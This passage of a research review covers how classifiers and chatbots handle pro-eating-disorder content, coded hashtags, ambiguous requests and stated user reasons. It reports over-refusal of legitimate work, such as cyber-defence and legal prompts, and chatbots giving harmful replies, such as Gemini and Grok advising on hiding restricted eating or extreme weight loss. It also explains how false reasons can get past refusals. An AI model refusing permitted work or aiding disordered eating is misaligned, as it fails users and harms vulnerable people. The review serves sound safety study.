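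The Tumblr data suggest that missed posts can greatly outnumber removals. Chancellor and colleagues found that moderators had removed 569 of about 877,000 posts between June and September 2016, or roughly one in 1,500. When three of the researchers rated 50 posts to check that they agreed with one another, at least two of them called 13 likely violations. The sample was small, and the removal count leaves out posts removed before June, but neither problem is likely to explain such a large gap. The researchers point out that members of pro-ED communities are unlikely to report posts they have gone looking for, and outsiders seldom come across them.

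The researchers avoided part of this problem by training their classifier on posts they had rated themselves and using the removals only as a test. The classifier did slightly worse on the removals than on the posts they had rated, with an F1 of 0.65 against 0.72. It also learned the researchers' reading of Tumblr's rules instead of the moderators'. That is probably an improvement, but other experts might have read the rules differently.

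Labels that researchers take from the posts themselves have a different weakness. The table shows five results from the review by Fardouly and colleagues.

| What the classifier predicted | Source of the labels | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a Tumblr post belonged to the pro-ana or pro-recovery community | Content of the posts | 81% |
| Whether a tweet promoted having an eating disorder | Content of the posts | 89% |
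| Whether a Twitter user had an eating disorder | The user's own statements on Twitter | 97% |
| Whether a Reddit user needed immediate support | Two clinical psychologists | 96% |
| Whether a woman had an eating disorder, was at high risk or had neither, based on her browsing history | Validated questionnaires | 53% |

The first task is the closest to telling our two posts apart, and about one in five of its predictions was wrong. The last classifier has by far the lowest score. Its task was harder than the others, with three possible answers and only browsing histories as input, but it is also the only classifier in the table that researchers compared with validated questionnaires. The 97% result shows that a classifier can find people who write like those who say they are ill, but not that it can find people who are ill and don't say so.

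Much of this research aims to find those people. In *Detecting Eating Disorders From Social Media Content*, D'Adamo, Moussaoui and colleagues (2026) note that fewer than 20% of people with eating disorders ever receive treatment. They want to use posts to identify people with symptoms and offer them support, and they conclude that this is feasible. They also find that platforms' own detection systems lack transparency and need improvement, and they want eating-disorder specialists to help develop better ones. A mistaken offer of help does less damage than a mistaken removal, although it can still offend, as it did Marie.

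### Why a random test hides drift

Developers usually test a classifier on labelled posts that they left out of its training data. The simplest way to choose these posts is to shuffle the collection and set some aside, but then the test posts are much like the training posts.

Suppose a classifier catches 90% of harmful posts with familiar spellings and 40% of those with new ones. Its developers collect a year of posts, set aside a random fifth for testing, and train it on the rest. Any spelling popular that year will appear in both parts, so the classifier catches about 90% in the test. Three months after it goes into use, 60% of harmful posts have newer spellings, so it catches only 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 40% = 60%. If the developers had trained it on the first nine months and tested it on the last three, they would have seen at least some of this drop before putting it into use.

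Chancellor and colleagues randomly split their acceptable Tumblr posts, which came from a ten-month collection, so their results don't show how quickly the classifier would have become outdated. A related problem arises when the same people write the training and test posts. *Identifying and Characterizing Eating Disorder Discourse on Chinese Social Media* reports F1 scores of 0.87 and 0.98 for the two stages of its classifier, but the test used additional posts from the same users. A classifier can do well on such a test partly by learning how particular people write, which doesn't help it classify posts by other people.

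Tests built from hashtag searches also leave out the posts those searches miss, and Shaveet and colleagues note that even studies of images often rely on such searches. A classifier could score well on every collected post and still fail on the missing ones.

### Searching for words used in similar contexts

Software can also look for new terms without a list, by checking which words appear in similar contexts. For the Tumblr classifier, the researchers represented each tag as a list of 128 numbers and adjusted them so that tags that often appeared together had similar numbers. The five tags nearest to "anorexia" included "bulimia" and the misspelling "anorexyc", even though no one had labeled "anorexyc" as a variant.

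"Thyghgapp" would probably end up near "thighgap" in the same way, but only after enough people had used it, so the method would miss our harmful post if it appeared before then. The method also places ordinary words near harmful tags. Another of the five tags nearest to "anorexia" was "okay", and "pretty" was among the nearest to "thinspo". A platform that automatically banned the tags nearest to banned ones would soon remove harmless posts, such as holiday photographs.

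The recovery post is a bigger problem because evasive tags can appear alongside recovery tags, as all ten did in Bickham and colleagues' TikTok data. A platform could block recovery posts if it used this kind of grouping to extend its ban, or let through videos glorifying eating disorders, which appeared under one of the ten tags, if it used the grouping to find safe tags. The method is useful for suggesting words that a person should look into, but it can't determine why someone used a word from the words that appear with it.

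Research on euphemisms uses whole sentences, which carry more information than a string of tags. *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation* (Zhu, Gong and colleagues, 2021) describes software that looks for ordinary words with a hidden meaning, such as "pot" for marijuana and "heater" for a gun. The software hides a known term in many sentences, uses a language model to predict which other words could fill the gap, and treats words that fit repeatedly as candidates. The paper reports detection accuracy 30% to 400% higher than that of an earlier approach that ignored the surrounding sentence.

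This method would work better on the everyday words that pro-ED communities have adopted than on "thyghgapp", which isn't an ordinary word. But it needs sentences, and many posts have only a picture and some tags. It also finds a term's hidden meaning but not the writer's purpose. A coded term would fit the gap in "I wasted years on ____", but the sentence would be about recovery.

### A language model that reads the policy

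A language model can take a post and the platform's rules as input and classify whether the post breaks them. It would probably recognize "thyghgapp" as a misspelling of "thighgap" and distinguish the caption that encourages weight loss from the one that expresses regret about it. It is the most likely of the four systems to classify both posts correctly.

An old hashtag is an easy test, though. Researchers have been writing about "thyghgapp" since 2016, so a language model may well have learned about it from their papers. A term that a community adopted last month will not be in the training data. *Understanding Gen Alpha Digital Language* (Mehta and Giunchiglia, 2025) tested GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3 on 100 recent expressions used by children and young teenagers. The models often failed to recognize harassment and manipulation disguised in this slang. Much stronger models have since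 replaced all four, so the results are weak evidence of how often a current model would fail. But when a word's meaning changes after a model's training ends, the model still has to work out the new meaning from context. If our harmful post had no caption and its tag were new, the model would have little context except the photograph.

Few tests have used eating-disorder posts specifically. *Artificial intelligence in eating disorder research*, a review of 66 studies from 2016 to 2025, found that 78.8% used traditional machine learning, 19.7% analysed language, and only one study involved conversational AI. A thinspiration caption can be warm and cheerful while congratulating someone on not eating. Winecoff and Klyman cite research from 2025 in which automated tools for detecting thinspiration routinely misread its sentiment, as judged by experts.

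A language model may also mistake a community's ordinary speech for abuse. The best measurements of this come from research outside eating disorders. Dorn, Kezar and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, studied slurs that LGBTQ+ people have reclaimed for themselves. They wrote test sentences from 109 templates in which the slurs were not derogatory. Gender-queer annotators judged how harmful each sentence would be, depending on who had written it. Five language models tended to mark texts by gender-queer authors as harmful when they were not. The models' F1 scores were lowest, at 0.24 or below, on texts that showed signs of coming from someone the slur targets.

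A classifier could make the same error with our recovery post by giving a word associated with harm more weight than everything around it. But knowing the writer's community would help less here than it does with slurs. A slur is much less likely to be an insult when the writer belongs to the group it targets, whereas members of an eating-disorder community wrote both our posts, so membership does little to distinguish them.

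### When the definition leaves something out

A model that follows a policy perfectly will still miss whatever the policy omits. Winecoff and Klyman describe an early AI safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, whose eating disorder category covered only content that "enables, encourages, or endorses acts of intentional self-harm". It explicitly excluded dieting advice and negative body image, although both are known risk factors for eating disorders. A caption that urges people to keep losing weight could count as dieting advice, so a system could allow our harmful post and still get a perfect score. A more capable model wouldn't fix this, because it would only apply the same definition more consistently.

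Many other lists of harms put eating disorders under self-harm, which can hide failures in a different way. If 20 of the 200 items in a self-harm test were about eating disorders, a system that got all 20 wrong and everything else right would score 90%. Its developers would have no reason to suspect a problem unless they looked at those 20 items separately.

Researchers' definitions vary too. The Tumblr raters counted general thinspiration as acceptable but the glorification of very thin body parts as a violation. Another team might count all thinspiration as pro-ED content. Classifiers trained on these two definitions would label many posts differently even if each applied its own definition perfectly, so their scores would not be comparable.

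If a platform broadened its eating-disorder category to include all dieting advice, it would catch more harmful posts, but it would also restrict a lot of ordinary material about weight loss, some of which doctors would endorse. The platform has to decide whether to accept that as a matter of policy, because a classifier's score doesn't show whether the tradeoff is acceptable.

### Training a classifier to state the intent first

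Most safety classifiers label text directly. *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) trained classifiers to write a sentence about what the user wanted before deciding whether the request was harmful. The study used chatbot prompts rather than social media posts.

The researchers started from WildGuardMix, an existing collection of prompts labelled as safe or harmful, and used three small models to estimate how likely each prompt was to be harmful. They kept the prompts with an average estimate between 35% and 65%, since these were the hard cases. Six university students then wrote a one-sentence description of the user's intent for each prompt and rated its harm on a four-point scale, which the researchers later reduced to safe or harmful. Half the annotations took less than a minute. After discarding unclear prompts and unusable annotations, the researchers had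 1,724 annotations of 1,275 prompts.

To check the labels, the researchers compared students' answers on 225 prompts that more than one student had annotated. Agreement on whether a prompt was safe or harmful was only moderate, at 0.55, about the same as among the researchers who rated Flickr users for Yom-Tov and colleagues. The students also disagreed with WildGuardMix's original label on 27.5% of prompts. Software that measures similarity in meaning gave two students' descriptions of the intent behind the same prompt an average score of 0.62, compared with 0.50 between a small language model's descriptions and the students'.

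The next table compares different ways of training that same small model. The scores are average F1 on five outside collections of test prompts.

| Training | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.749 |
| Examples of intent and label | 0.792 |
| Reward for a correct label | 0.818 |
| Reward for a correct label and an accurate intent | 0.836 |

The best version beat GPT-5.4, a much larger general-purpose model that scored 0.815 without special training. The last two rows are the fairest test of whether intent matters, because both versions had to state an intent but only one was rewarded for getting it right. Their scores differed by 0.018, and the uncertainty ranges overlap slightly. The reward for intent helped most on a test of over-refusal, where F1 rose from 0.904 to 0.958, and on real conversations with a chatbot. It slightly lowered scores on two of the other three collections.

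Some of the benefit seems to come from better labels. In a separate comparison, Ferrao and colleagues trained one model three times on the same prompts. It scored 0.800 with the original labels, 0.811 with the students' labels, and 0.822 with the students' labels and intents. Replacing the labels therefore produced half of the improvement, which is further evidence that classifiers learn the mistakes in their training data.

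Another method, which penalized the model for inferring plausible but wrong intents, is less convincing than its headline score of 0.812 suggests. That score came from its best run, while its two variants averaged 0.795 and 0.786 over ten runs, compared with 0.792 before the extra training. The rewards for accurate intent also depended on a second language model's judgment. In a check of 100 cases from a related experiment, that model's judgments matched an expert's on 74, while two humans agreed with each other on 80.

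When the version trained only on examples missed a harmful prompt, the intent it wrote down often repeated the prompt's cover story. In real conversations, it also flagged harmless prompts because of alarming words, sometimes after correctly describing the user's harmless goal. The reward for accurate intent corrected some of these cases by tying the label more closely to the stated intent. A classifier that made the same mistake with our recovery post might write "to discourage people from chasing a thigh gap" and still flag the post because of the hashtag.

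Nobody has tested that, though. The study's summary of its harm categories includes fraud, weapons and hate speech but doesn't mention eating disorders. Its test collections date from 2023 to 2025, so they can't show how the classifier would handle newer terms.

"Intent" also has a narrow meaning in this study. The students had to work from the prompt alone and not guess at motives the text didn't support. Their descriptions therefore record what a request asks for, which helps when someone hides a harmful request inside a story but not when the request is plain and the motive is unstated. All four people who ask how to get used to eating less would receive the same description, perhaps "to learn how people adapt to eating less", and the same label.

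## Tests of how language models respond to ambiguous requests

A safety classifier only labels a request, but a chatbot also has to reply, and the user can then explain what they meant. Researchers therefore have more to test. They can vary the purpose of a request while keeping the task the same, let the user explain after an unhelpful reply, or collect requests from people whose purpose the researchers already know.

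*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026) describes older tests of over-refusal, which used harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. XSTest included 250 such prompts, all handwritten, and OR-Bench included 80,000.

### One task, three purposes

Someone who asks how to open a lock without its key might say they are locked out of their own shed, say they want to get into a neighbour's house, or give no reason. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 115 sets of prompts that vary in this way. Each set has a benign version, a malicious version and a "dual-use" version that could have either purpose, plus four rewordings of the dual-use one. The sets contain 805 prompts in total. GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts, and another model scored the replies for helpfulness and safety.

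Because the task stays the same, a difference between replies is unlikely to come from one topic being more technical or alarming than another. The researchers could also check whether a model gave safe replies to all three versions of a task, which an average doesn't show. For example, a model that gives three unsafe replies to three sets of three prompts averages 67% safe. If all three unsafe replies are in one set, the other two sets are entirely safe, but if each set has one, no set is. GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had similar averages, but GPT-5.4 was safe across whole sets more often.

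The researchers also scored usefulness from 0 to 1, giving zero to any unsafe reply. GPT-5.4 did best with an average of 0.56, and the average for all 20 models was 0.42. A perfect score isn't realistic, because a model can often do little to help safely with a malicious request. But on dual-use prompts, most of the loss came from unsafe replies rather than excessive caution. When a model replied safely to both the benign and dual-use versions of a prompt, the dual-use reply scored only 0.04 lower.

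Models' behaviour also changed between rewordings of the same dual-use request. On average, a model's replies were all safe in 53% of the sets of five wordings, all unsafe in 21% and mixed in 25%. Uppaal and colleagues attribute these changes to the wording, but chance may have contributed. Many of the models ran on default settings, which normally make replies vary even when the prompt is identical. Sending each wording several times would have shown how much of the variation was random.

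### A vague answer or a safer task

Models rarely refused the dual-use prompts outright. The researchers sorted nearly all the replies into three other kinds.

| Kind of reply | Share judged unsafe |
|---|---|
| Direct answer to the original request | 52.1% |
| General answer to the original request, without instructions | 58.1% |
| Specific help with a safer version of the task | 18.7% |

General answers were no safer than direct ones. A reply can leave out the instructions and still reveal which method works or where something is weak. For the question about getting used to eating less, a general answer would give an overview of how people manage it. Explaining the effects of undereating instead would be safer, even in much more detail.

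The real advantage is probably smaller than the one in the table. The test didn't assign a type of reply to each prompt, so the models may have given general answers mainly to the riskiest prompts. The third category is also partly safe by definition, since a reply counts only if it moves to a safer task. Nearly one in five of those replies was still unsafe, so the definition can't explain the whole result. A fairer test would instruct the same model to answer the same prompts in each of the three ways.

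The true share of unsafe replies may be higher than these figures. Four students rated a sample of one model's replies for harm on a scale from 0 to 3. On dual-use prompts, the scoring model's ratings averaged 0.71 points lower than the students'.

Uppaal and colleagues also examined why models gave unsafe replies. They showed each model the dual-use prompts it had answered unsafely, without its earlier replies, and asked whether a full answer, a limited answer or a refusal would be appropriate. Some models mostly chose a full answer, so they had apparently not recognized the risk. GPT-5.4 more often chose a limited answer or a refusal, even though its earlier replies had been unsafe. Better inference about intent wouldn't prevent those replies, because the model could already identify requests that needed care.

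### Training a model on its replies

Uppaal and colleagues connect GPT-5.4's pattern with safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5. Before that, OpenAI trained its models to answer requests they judged acceptable and refuse the rest. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a failure of this approach in which an earlier model, o3, gave a full technical answer to a question about pyrotechnics but refused a more suspicious wording that asked for the same information.

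Safe-completion training has two stages. The model first learns from examples of three kinds of reply: a direct answer, a general answer that stays within the safety rules, and a refusal that offers alternatives. It then produces replies of its own, and a separate scoring system rates each one from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and for safety. The reward is the product of the two:

reward = helpfulness × safety

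Some invented scores show the effect.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete but dangerous answer | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Detailed answer that partly breaks the rules | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Safe explanation with useful alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

If OpenAI added the scores instead, the dangerous answer would get 1.0 and the flat refusal 1.1, so training would only slightly favour the refusal. Multiplication gives a wholly unsafe reply a score of zero, however helpful it is, and a flat refusal a score close to zero, which pushes the model towards replies that are both safe and helpful. Useful alternatives and a well-explained refusal both count towards helpfulness.

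Under OpenAI's rules on illicit behaviour, the model should refuse if a user clearly states an intention to cause harm, even if the rules would otherwise allow the information. Users can avoid this refusal by not mentioning a harmful aim, so the rule mostly affects people who are candid or careless.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. A grading model labelled each prompt as benign, dual-use or malicious from its text alone, so it had the same limits as any other system that infers intent from wording. The researchers say the model tended to label cautiously and marked some arguably dual-use prompts as malicious. Some of the "malicious" prompts may therefore have come from people who meant no harm, in which case a more helpful reply was an improvement.

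The cleanest comparison used two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the others. Its safe replies were slightly more helpful on benign and dual-use prompts, and more than one point more helpful on malicious ones, on a scale from 1 to 4. GPT-5 showed larger gains over o3. Its share of safe replies was 9 percentage points higher on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones. But GPT-5 is also a more capable model with a different design, so these gains can't all be attributed to the new training.

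GPT-5's remaining failures were also less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of its unsafe replies were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Making failures less harmful is valuable when nobody can reliably tell who is asking, since some people with harmful aims will get an answer whatever the system does.

Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy reached similar conclusions on 2,000 prompts. They judged the safe-completion version of the controlled pair safe 90% of the time, against 87% for the other version. They found it more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

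These results seem to conflict with the finding that general answers are often unsafe, since OpenAI's training examples include general answers. The findings probably differ because the two groups used different standards. OpenAI's policy allows broad overviews even of criminal tactics, as long as they don't make the crime much easier, and a stricter grader could call the same overview unsafe. OpenAI's training also rewards useful alternatives, so it may produce many of the replies that Uppaal and colleagues found safest.

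### How people react to partial answers

A safer reply won't help much if it drives people away. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, 480 participants in the United States role-played users with harmless and harmful motives, asked a chatbot neutral-sounding questions and rated its replies, which ranged from a flat refusal to a full answer. Participants liked full answers best, even when playing someone with a harmful motive. Their second choice was "partial compliance", a general answer without usable details, which lowered positive ratings less than half as much as a flat refusal did. The assigned motive had almost no effect on the ratings, which depended most on whether the reply matched what the participant expected.

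The nine language models in the study rarely gave partial answers by default. The researchers also examined six models that score replies, including several of a kind developers use in training. These six often scored partial answers below other kinds of refusal, so developers who relied on them could end up training chatbots to refuse in ways people dislike.

However, the study doesn't show that partial answers are the right choice. Its partial answers were deliberately vague and gave no indication that anything had been withheld, so a user who didn't know something was missing would have no reason to look for it elsewhere. The researchers had also screened the replies for harmful content, so the ratings don't measure how often a model would get such a reply wrong. The participants were also playing roles, and someone who actually has an eating disorder might find a friendly, vague reply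 less hurtful than a refusal, or might take its friendliness as approval.

### When users explain themselves

A model can also find out what the user wants. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, tells them to ask clarifying questions, where appropriate, if the right action depends on the user's goals. *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when users explain themselves without being asked.

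The CarryOnBench benchmark begins with 398 questions that sound harmful but have a harmless purpose. In one example, someone asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media and then says they are taking a marketing course. A language model played the user in 5,970 conversations, following a plan that set the type of each message, such as an explanation, a complaint or a simple "okay".

For each question, the researchers made a checklist of about 18 pieces of harmless information that would serve the user's real purpose. They measured how much of this information each model supplied over the whole conversation. They also scored the harmfulness of every reply from 1 to 5, where 4 or above counts as harmful, and recorded the highest score in each conversation. The table shows five of the 14 models.

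| Model | First reply | Purpose stated at the start | Conversation without explanation | Conversation with explanation | Harm score without and with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 10.5% | 25.2% | 15.3% | 52.5% | 1.9, 2.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2% | 45.9% | 28.5% | 49.9% | 1.7, 2.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.4% | 63.2% | 42.8% | 65.4% | 2.1, 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 29.6% | 67.6% | 44.1% | 66.3% | 3.1, 3.9 |
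| Qwen3-Next-80B | 30.6% | 70.7% | 49.6% | 75.2% | 3.3, 3.9 |

The first replies from the 14 models covered 10.5% to 37.6% of the checklist. When the user gave the purpose at the start, this rose to 25.1% to 72.1%, so the models had been withholding information they could provide. Conversations in which the user explained the purpose at some point covered 37.0% to 75.2%.

Zheng and colleagues emphasize that 13 of the 14 models supplied more in these conversations than when the user gave the purpose at the start, and suggest that building up context over a conversation works better than explaining immediately. But the conversations averaged four replies, and a model got credit for anything it said in any of them, while an immediate explanation got only one reply. It is fairer to compare conversations with and without an explanation, and there explaining added 17 to 37 percentage points, which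 is still a large gain.

Explaining also raised the final harm score by 0.4 to 1.3 points, with the smallest rise for Claude Haiku 4.5. Qwen3-Next-80B was the most useful model after an explanation, but its harm score averaged 3.9, as did those of three other models. Because scores are whole numbers, an average of 3.9 means that more than 40% of the conversations contained a reply that scored 4 or 5. Conversations with explanations ended at similar levels of harm whether the first reply had refused or mostly complied.

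When the user explained the purpose of a request, the next reply was 16.4 percentage points more useful than that model's average, and its harm score rose by 0.32. Asking the question again with the purpose included made the reply 14.9 points more useful but raised the harm score by 0.84. Complaining about a refusal made the next reply 7.1 points less useful without making it safer. The least useful replies followed messages like "okay" or "let me think". Zheng and colleagues take this to mean that models treat a user who pauses as suspicious, but a simpler explanation is that such messages don't ask for anything.

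All the simulated users told the truth about their purpose, but a liar could send the same messages and would get the same replies. The usefulness scores therefore show what honest users gain by explaining themselves, and the harm scores give a rough idea of what a liar could gain.

### When a true explanation backfires

A true explanation sometimes makes refusal more likely. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests that students made to chatbots during a US cyber-defence competition, in which teams protect live computer systems from professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but the three models, which date from 2024, refused 12.2% of them.

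Models refused 30.5% of requests containing one of 11 security terms, such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest. The two groups were different requests from real students, and those with security terms may have asked for riskier things, although Campbell and colleagues describe the groups as equivalent in meaning. The models were also reacting to more than a list of words. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a numerical representation of the whole prompt's meaning predicted refusals with a score of 0.83, while the security terms and claims of authorization together scored only 0.57.

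Students who said they had permission, for example by mentioning their defending team, were refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for those who didn't. When a request included both a security term and a claim of permission, the refusal rate was 50.0%, but the published percentages imply that this figure is based on only about ten requests.

The researchers also had a language model rewrite requests to remove the claims of permission, and refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence that the claims caused some of the refusals. However, the paper describes rewriting requests that models had already refused. If the researchers resent only those requests, some of the fall could be due to chance, because a model sometimes answers a request on a second attempt. Their software also overcounted refusals. In a check of 200 replies, it counted half as refusals, while human readers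 counted 35%.

Kucherenko and colleagues found the same effect with a more controlled design. They gave four models identical harmless prompts with and without an opening statement that the user was a defence lawyer or worked for a supreme court. These statements significantly increased refusals in three of the models. The fourth, Qwen 3, almost never refused. The researchers also tested paragraphs from Swiss court judgments. In English, the supreme-court statement raised Llama 3.1's refusal rate from 18.8% to 69.0%, while Gemma 4 hardly refused with or without it. These models are small enough to run on an office computer, so larger ones may behave differently.

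A user's stated role can also make a model's reply less cautious. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) gave 41 models the same mental health cases from the point of view of a patient, a caregiver or a clinician. Models advised consulting a professional in 95% of replies to patients and caregivers, but in only 66% of replies to clinicians. The pattern held for every model. This is fairly sensible, since a clinician is already a professional. The result shows that an unverified role can lead a model to omit a precaution, but not that the models gave clinicians riskier information.

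### What a stated reason is worth

A stated reason is evidence about intent, but anyone can easily give one, so its value as evidence depends on who does. Suppose that 1,000 people ask the same question and 50 of them intend harm. At first, 300 of the other 950 give a reassuring reason, and so do five of the 50. Only 1.6% of the people who give a reason (five of 305) intend harm, compared with 5% of everyone who asks, so giving a reason is evidence of harmless intent.

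Then word spreads that the reason works, and 45 of the harm-seekers start giving it. Harm-seekers now make up 45 of the 345 people who give a reason, or 13%. With the penalties used earlier for wrong answers and wrong refusals, the best reply to this group changes from a full answer to a bounded one. Among those who give no reason, five of 655, or 0.8%, are harm-seeking, so giving no reason is now the better sign of harmless intent.

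Claims of permission may backfire because, as Campbell and colleagues suggest, models have learned to associate them with people trying to get past their safety training. If most such claims in a model's training data were false, treating them as a warning would have been correct there. At the competition, every claim was true, so the association was misleading. A model that reads only the message can't easily tell which situation it is in.

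A chatbot can limit the damage from false reasons by fitting its reply to the reason given, instead of answering the original question once the user supplies one. If someone says they are a worried parent, it can explain how to raise the subject with a child and when to see a doctor. A real parent would get what they need, and someone using the story to obtain tips would get little. This works less well when the honest person and the liar want the same information. A teenager posing as a parent to learn how to avoid being caught would still get a useful answer.

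A company can also make a reason harder to fake, for example by confirming that an account belongs to a hospital. But parents and people in recovery have no credential to show. If chatbots gave fuller answers only to people with proof, they would favour professionals over those most affected.

The user's explanations in CarryOnBench make the user's intent clear, but even an honest explanation is weak evidence about whether someone is vulnerable. An eating-disorder question can remain risky when the intent is known, for instance when someone sincerely believes that restricting food is healthy.

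### No test of newly coined language

None of these studies reports how models handle a community's newly coined vocabulary. GPT-5.4 wrote the OpenSafeIntent prompts, building on an older collection, so the prompts could not have included words coined after its training ended. Their rewordings were meant to preserve meaning and ambiguity, not to disguise anything. CarryOnBench takes its questions from an earlier benchmark, and the model that played the user had instructions to write in casual, everyday language. OpenAI's sample of real ChatGPT prompts may contain slang or coded terms, but Yuan and colleagues don't report separate results for them.

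The cyber-defence study comes closest because the students used the language of their field. But words like "exploit" are established jargon that appears in many manuals and articles, and the models associated them with danger. If a model hasn't learned a word that a pro-eating-disorder community adopted last month, it may make the opposite error, treating a harmful request as an ordinary one and answering in full. A test made up of familiar words would not reveal this, and a model could look better on over-refusal because it had failed to detect the risk.

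Developers therefore can't use these benchmarks to determine whether a model will still respond well when a community changes its language. The results give some reason to doubt it, because models often gave inconsistent replies to rewordings in plain English, and an unfamiliar term should make a request harder to understand.

The matched design could be extended to test this. Researchers could write three versions of one request, one in plain words, one with an old coded term and one with a term that appeared after the model's training ended. They could also add a harmless request that uses the new term. Borrowing another idea from Uppaal and colleagues, they could separately ask the model what the request meant. If the model didn't know the term, it would need newer information. If it knew the term but still gave a harmful answer, the problem would be in how it replies.

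Such a test would need insiders' help and regular updates, like the video collection that Shaveet and colleagues propose. Researchers would also have to keep the terms private, since vulnerable readers and the next generation of models could learn them if they were published.

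## What clinicians, patients and company records report about chatbots

People already use chatbots for help with eating disorders. According to *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care*, a 2026 review, Linardon and colleagues found in 2025 that clinicians used language models for administrative work, while members of the public used them for education and self-help. These conversations are mostly private, and benchmarks such as OpenSafeIntent and CarryOnBench can't show what they are like because a language model writes the questions or plays the user. Some evidence about real conversations comes from people who treat or have eating disorders and from organizations that run chatbots.

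### Fifteen specialists and seven kinds of risk

Winecoff and Klyman interviewed 15 specialists, starting with people they already knew and finding others through them. Most were psychologists who treat or study eating disorders. The others were a dietitian, a psychiatrist, an advocate, and a current and a former employee of Graphika, a company that analyses online networks. Some had helped build AI tools for eating disorders. Others knew so little about AI that the researchers explained it during the interview or asked about social media instead. Each interview lasted between 30 minutes and an hour, and the specialists later checked their quotations and commented on the researchers' interpretation.

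The researchers sorted the risks into seven overlapping categories. The illustrations in the table are deliberately mild.

| Category of risk | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Generalized diet and health advice | A chatbot gives a standard "healthy" weight range to someone it knows nothing about |
| Encouraging disordered behaviours | A chatbot congratulates someone for sticking to a dangerous diet |
| Helping to conceal symptoms | A chatbot helps someone keep an illness secret from their family |
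| Creating thinspiration | An image generator makes a user's favourite singer look thinner |
| Reinforcing negative self-beliefs and comparisons | A user says they are a failure, and the chatbot agrees |
| Promoting excessive focus on the body | A relaxation exercise asks the user to concentrate on their stomach |
| Perpetuating narrow views of eating disorders | Every patient in a chatbot's stories is a thin young white woman |

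Much of this would get past a filter for open encouragement of eating disorders, because the replies resemble ordinary help. Brittany Matheson, a psychologist at Stanford, once warned software developers against relaxation prompts that named parts of the body, since these could set off harmful preoccupations. Negative self-beliefs are especially hard to filter because they aren't tied to any topic, and each exchange may look harmless while the effect builds up over many.

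On services that let people design their own chatbot characters, some characters reportedly act as eating-disorder "coaches". The character's creator has already written down the harmful purpose, so the platform doesn't need to guess what the user wants.

### What a clinician would notice

A clinician can respond to the worry behind a question. Savannah Erwin, a postdoctoral fellow at the University of North Carolina, gave the example of a patient who asks why they need to eat as much as they've been told to. A chatbot would probably give the factual answer, but Erwin said a clinician might remark that the patient sounds unsure how to nourish themselves, and ask what nourishing themselves would mean. Clinicians do this to avoid arguing logically with an illness that doesn't follow logic.

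Clinicians also notice how people take advice. A patient with anorexia may turn accurate information about a "normal" diet into a strict rule, so it can be more dangerous for that patient than for someone who would treat it as a rough guide. Fixed attention is another sign. Ashley Moskovich, a psychiatry researcher at Duke University, said that looking at pictures of stomachs or thighs becomes a problem when a person can't look away.

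A positive answer can be a warning sign. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, described a chatbot that used prewritten replies. It asked users to name something they appreciated about themselves and praised whatever they wrote. When clinicians reviewed the conversations, they found that some users had said they appreciated being able to see their bones, and the team changed the design.

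A chatbot with access to earlier conversations might detect some of these patterns, such as a user repeatedly asking about the same fear. But it would have to store more personal data, and Winecoff and Klyman consider current emotion-detection technology unreliable. The specialists also disagreed about whether weight-loss advice is ever more helpful than harmful, so a company that hired them to label replies would get conflicting labels for some ordinary questions.

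Winecoff and Klyman interviewed 15 people but recruited none of them as patients. They wanted professional and advocacy expertise, and worried that discussing triggering replies could harm people who had been ill. At least one interviewee, the advocate Sharon Maxwell, had lived with an eating disorder for years, though. Recruiting through personal contacts may also have produced a group with similar concerns.

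The researchers also did not measure how often any of these risks occurs. Their examples from public systems include a December 2024 conversation in which Google's Gemini advised a user on hiding restricted eating, and a July 2025 conversation in which xAI's Grok gave guidance on extreme weight loss after the user had disclosed an unhealthy aim. The researchers picked these examples to illustrate their categories and left out the most extreme ones they found, so the examples show that such replies were possible but not that they were common. The Grok example is still informative because the user had stated the intent, so Grok did not have to infer it.

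### Ten days with a recovery chatbot

*Private Yet Social* (2024) describes a ten-day study in which researchers gave 26 people with eating disorders a chatbot designed to support recovery and observed how they used it. The chatbot ran on a 2023 version of GPT-4.

Participants valued being able to describe their experiences and think about their goals without being judged. But some replies echoed the illness by encouraging impulsive reactions, drawing attention to weight or supporting dieting, according to Winecoff and Klyman, who discuss the study. Participants missed some harmful replies, partly because they trusted the chatbot without question.

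Complaints and satisfaction ratings are poor measures of safety because a user who accepts a harmful reply as good advice won't report it and may rate the conversation highly. A developer who relied only on these measures could conclude that the chatbot was working well.

Everyone who used the chatbot had an eating disorder, and its designers knew this. Unlike general-purpose chatbots, it didn't have to distinguish patients from parents or researchers, yet some of its replies were still harmful.

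Ten days is too short to tell whether the chatbot helped anyone recover, and 26 people are too few to estimate how often harm occurs. People who volunteer to try a recovery chatbot are also presumably at least curious about recovery, so the study provides little evidence about people who use chatbots to stay ill. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, but there is no obvious reason to think users have become more sceptical of them.

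### Clinicians review generated replies

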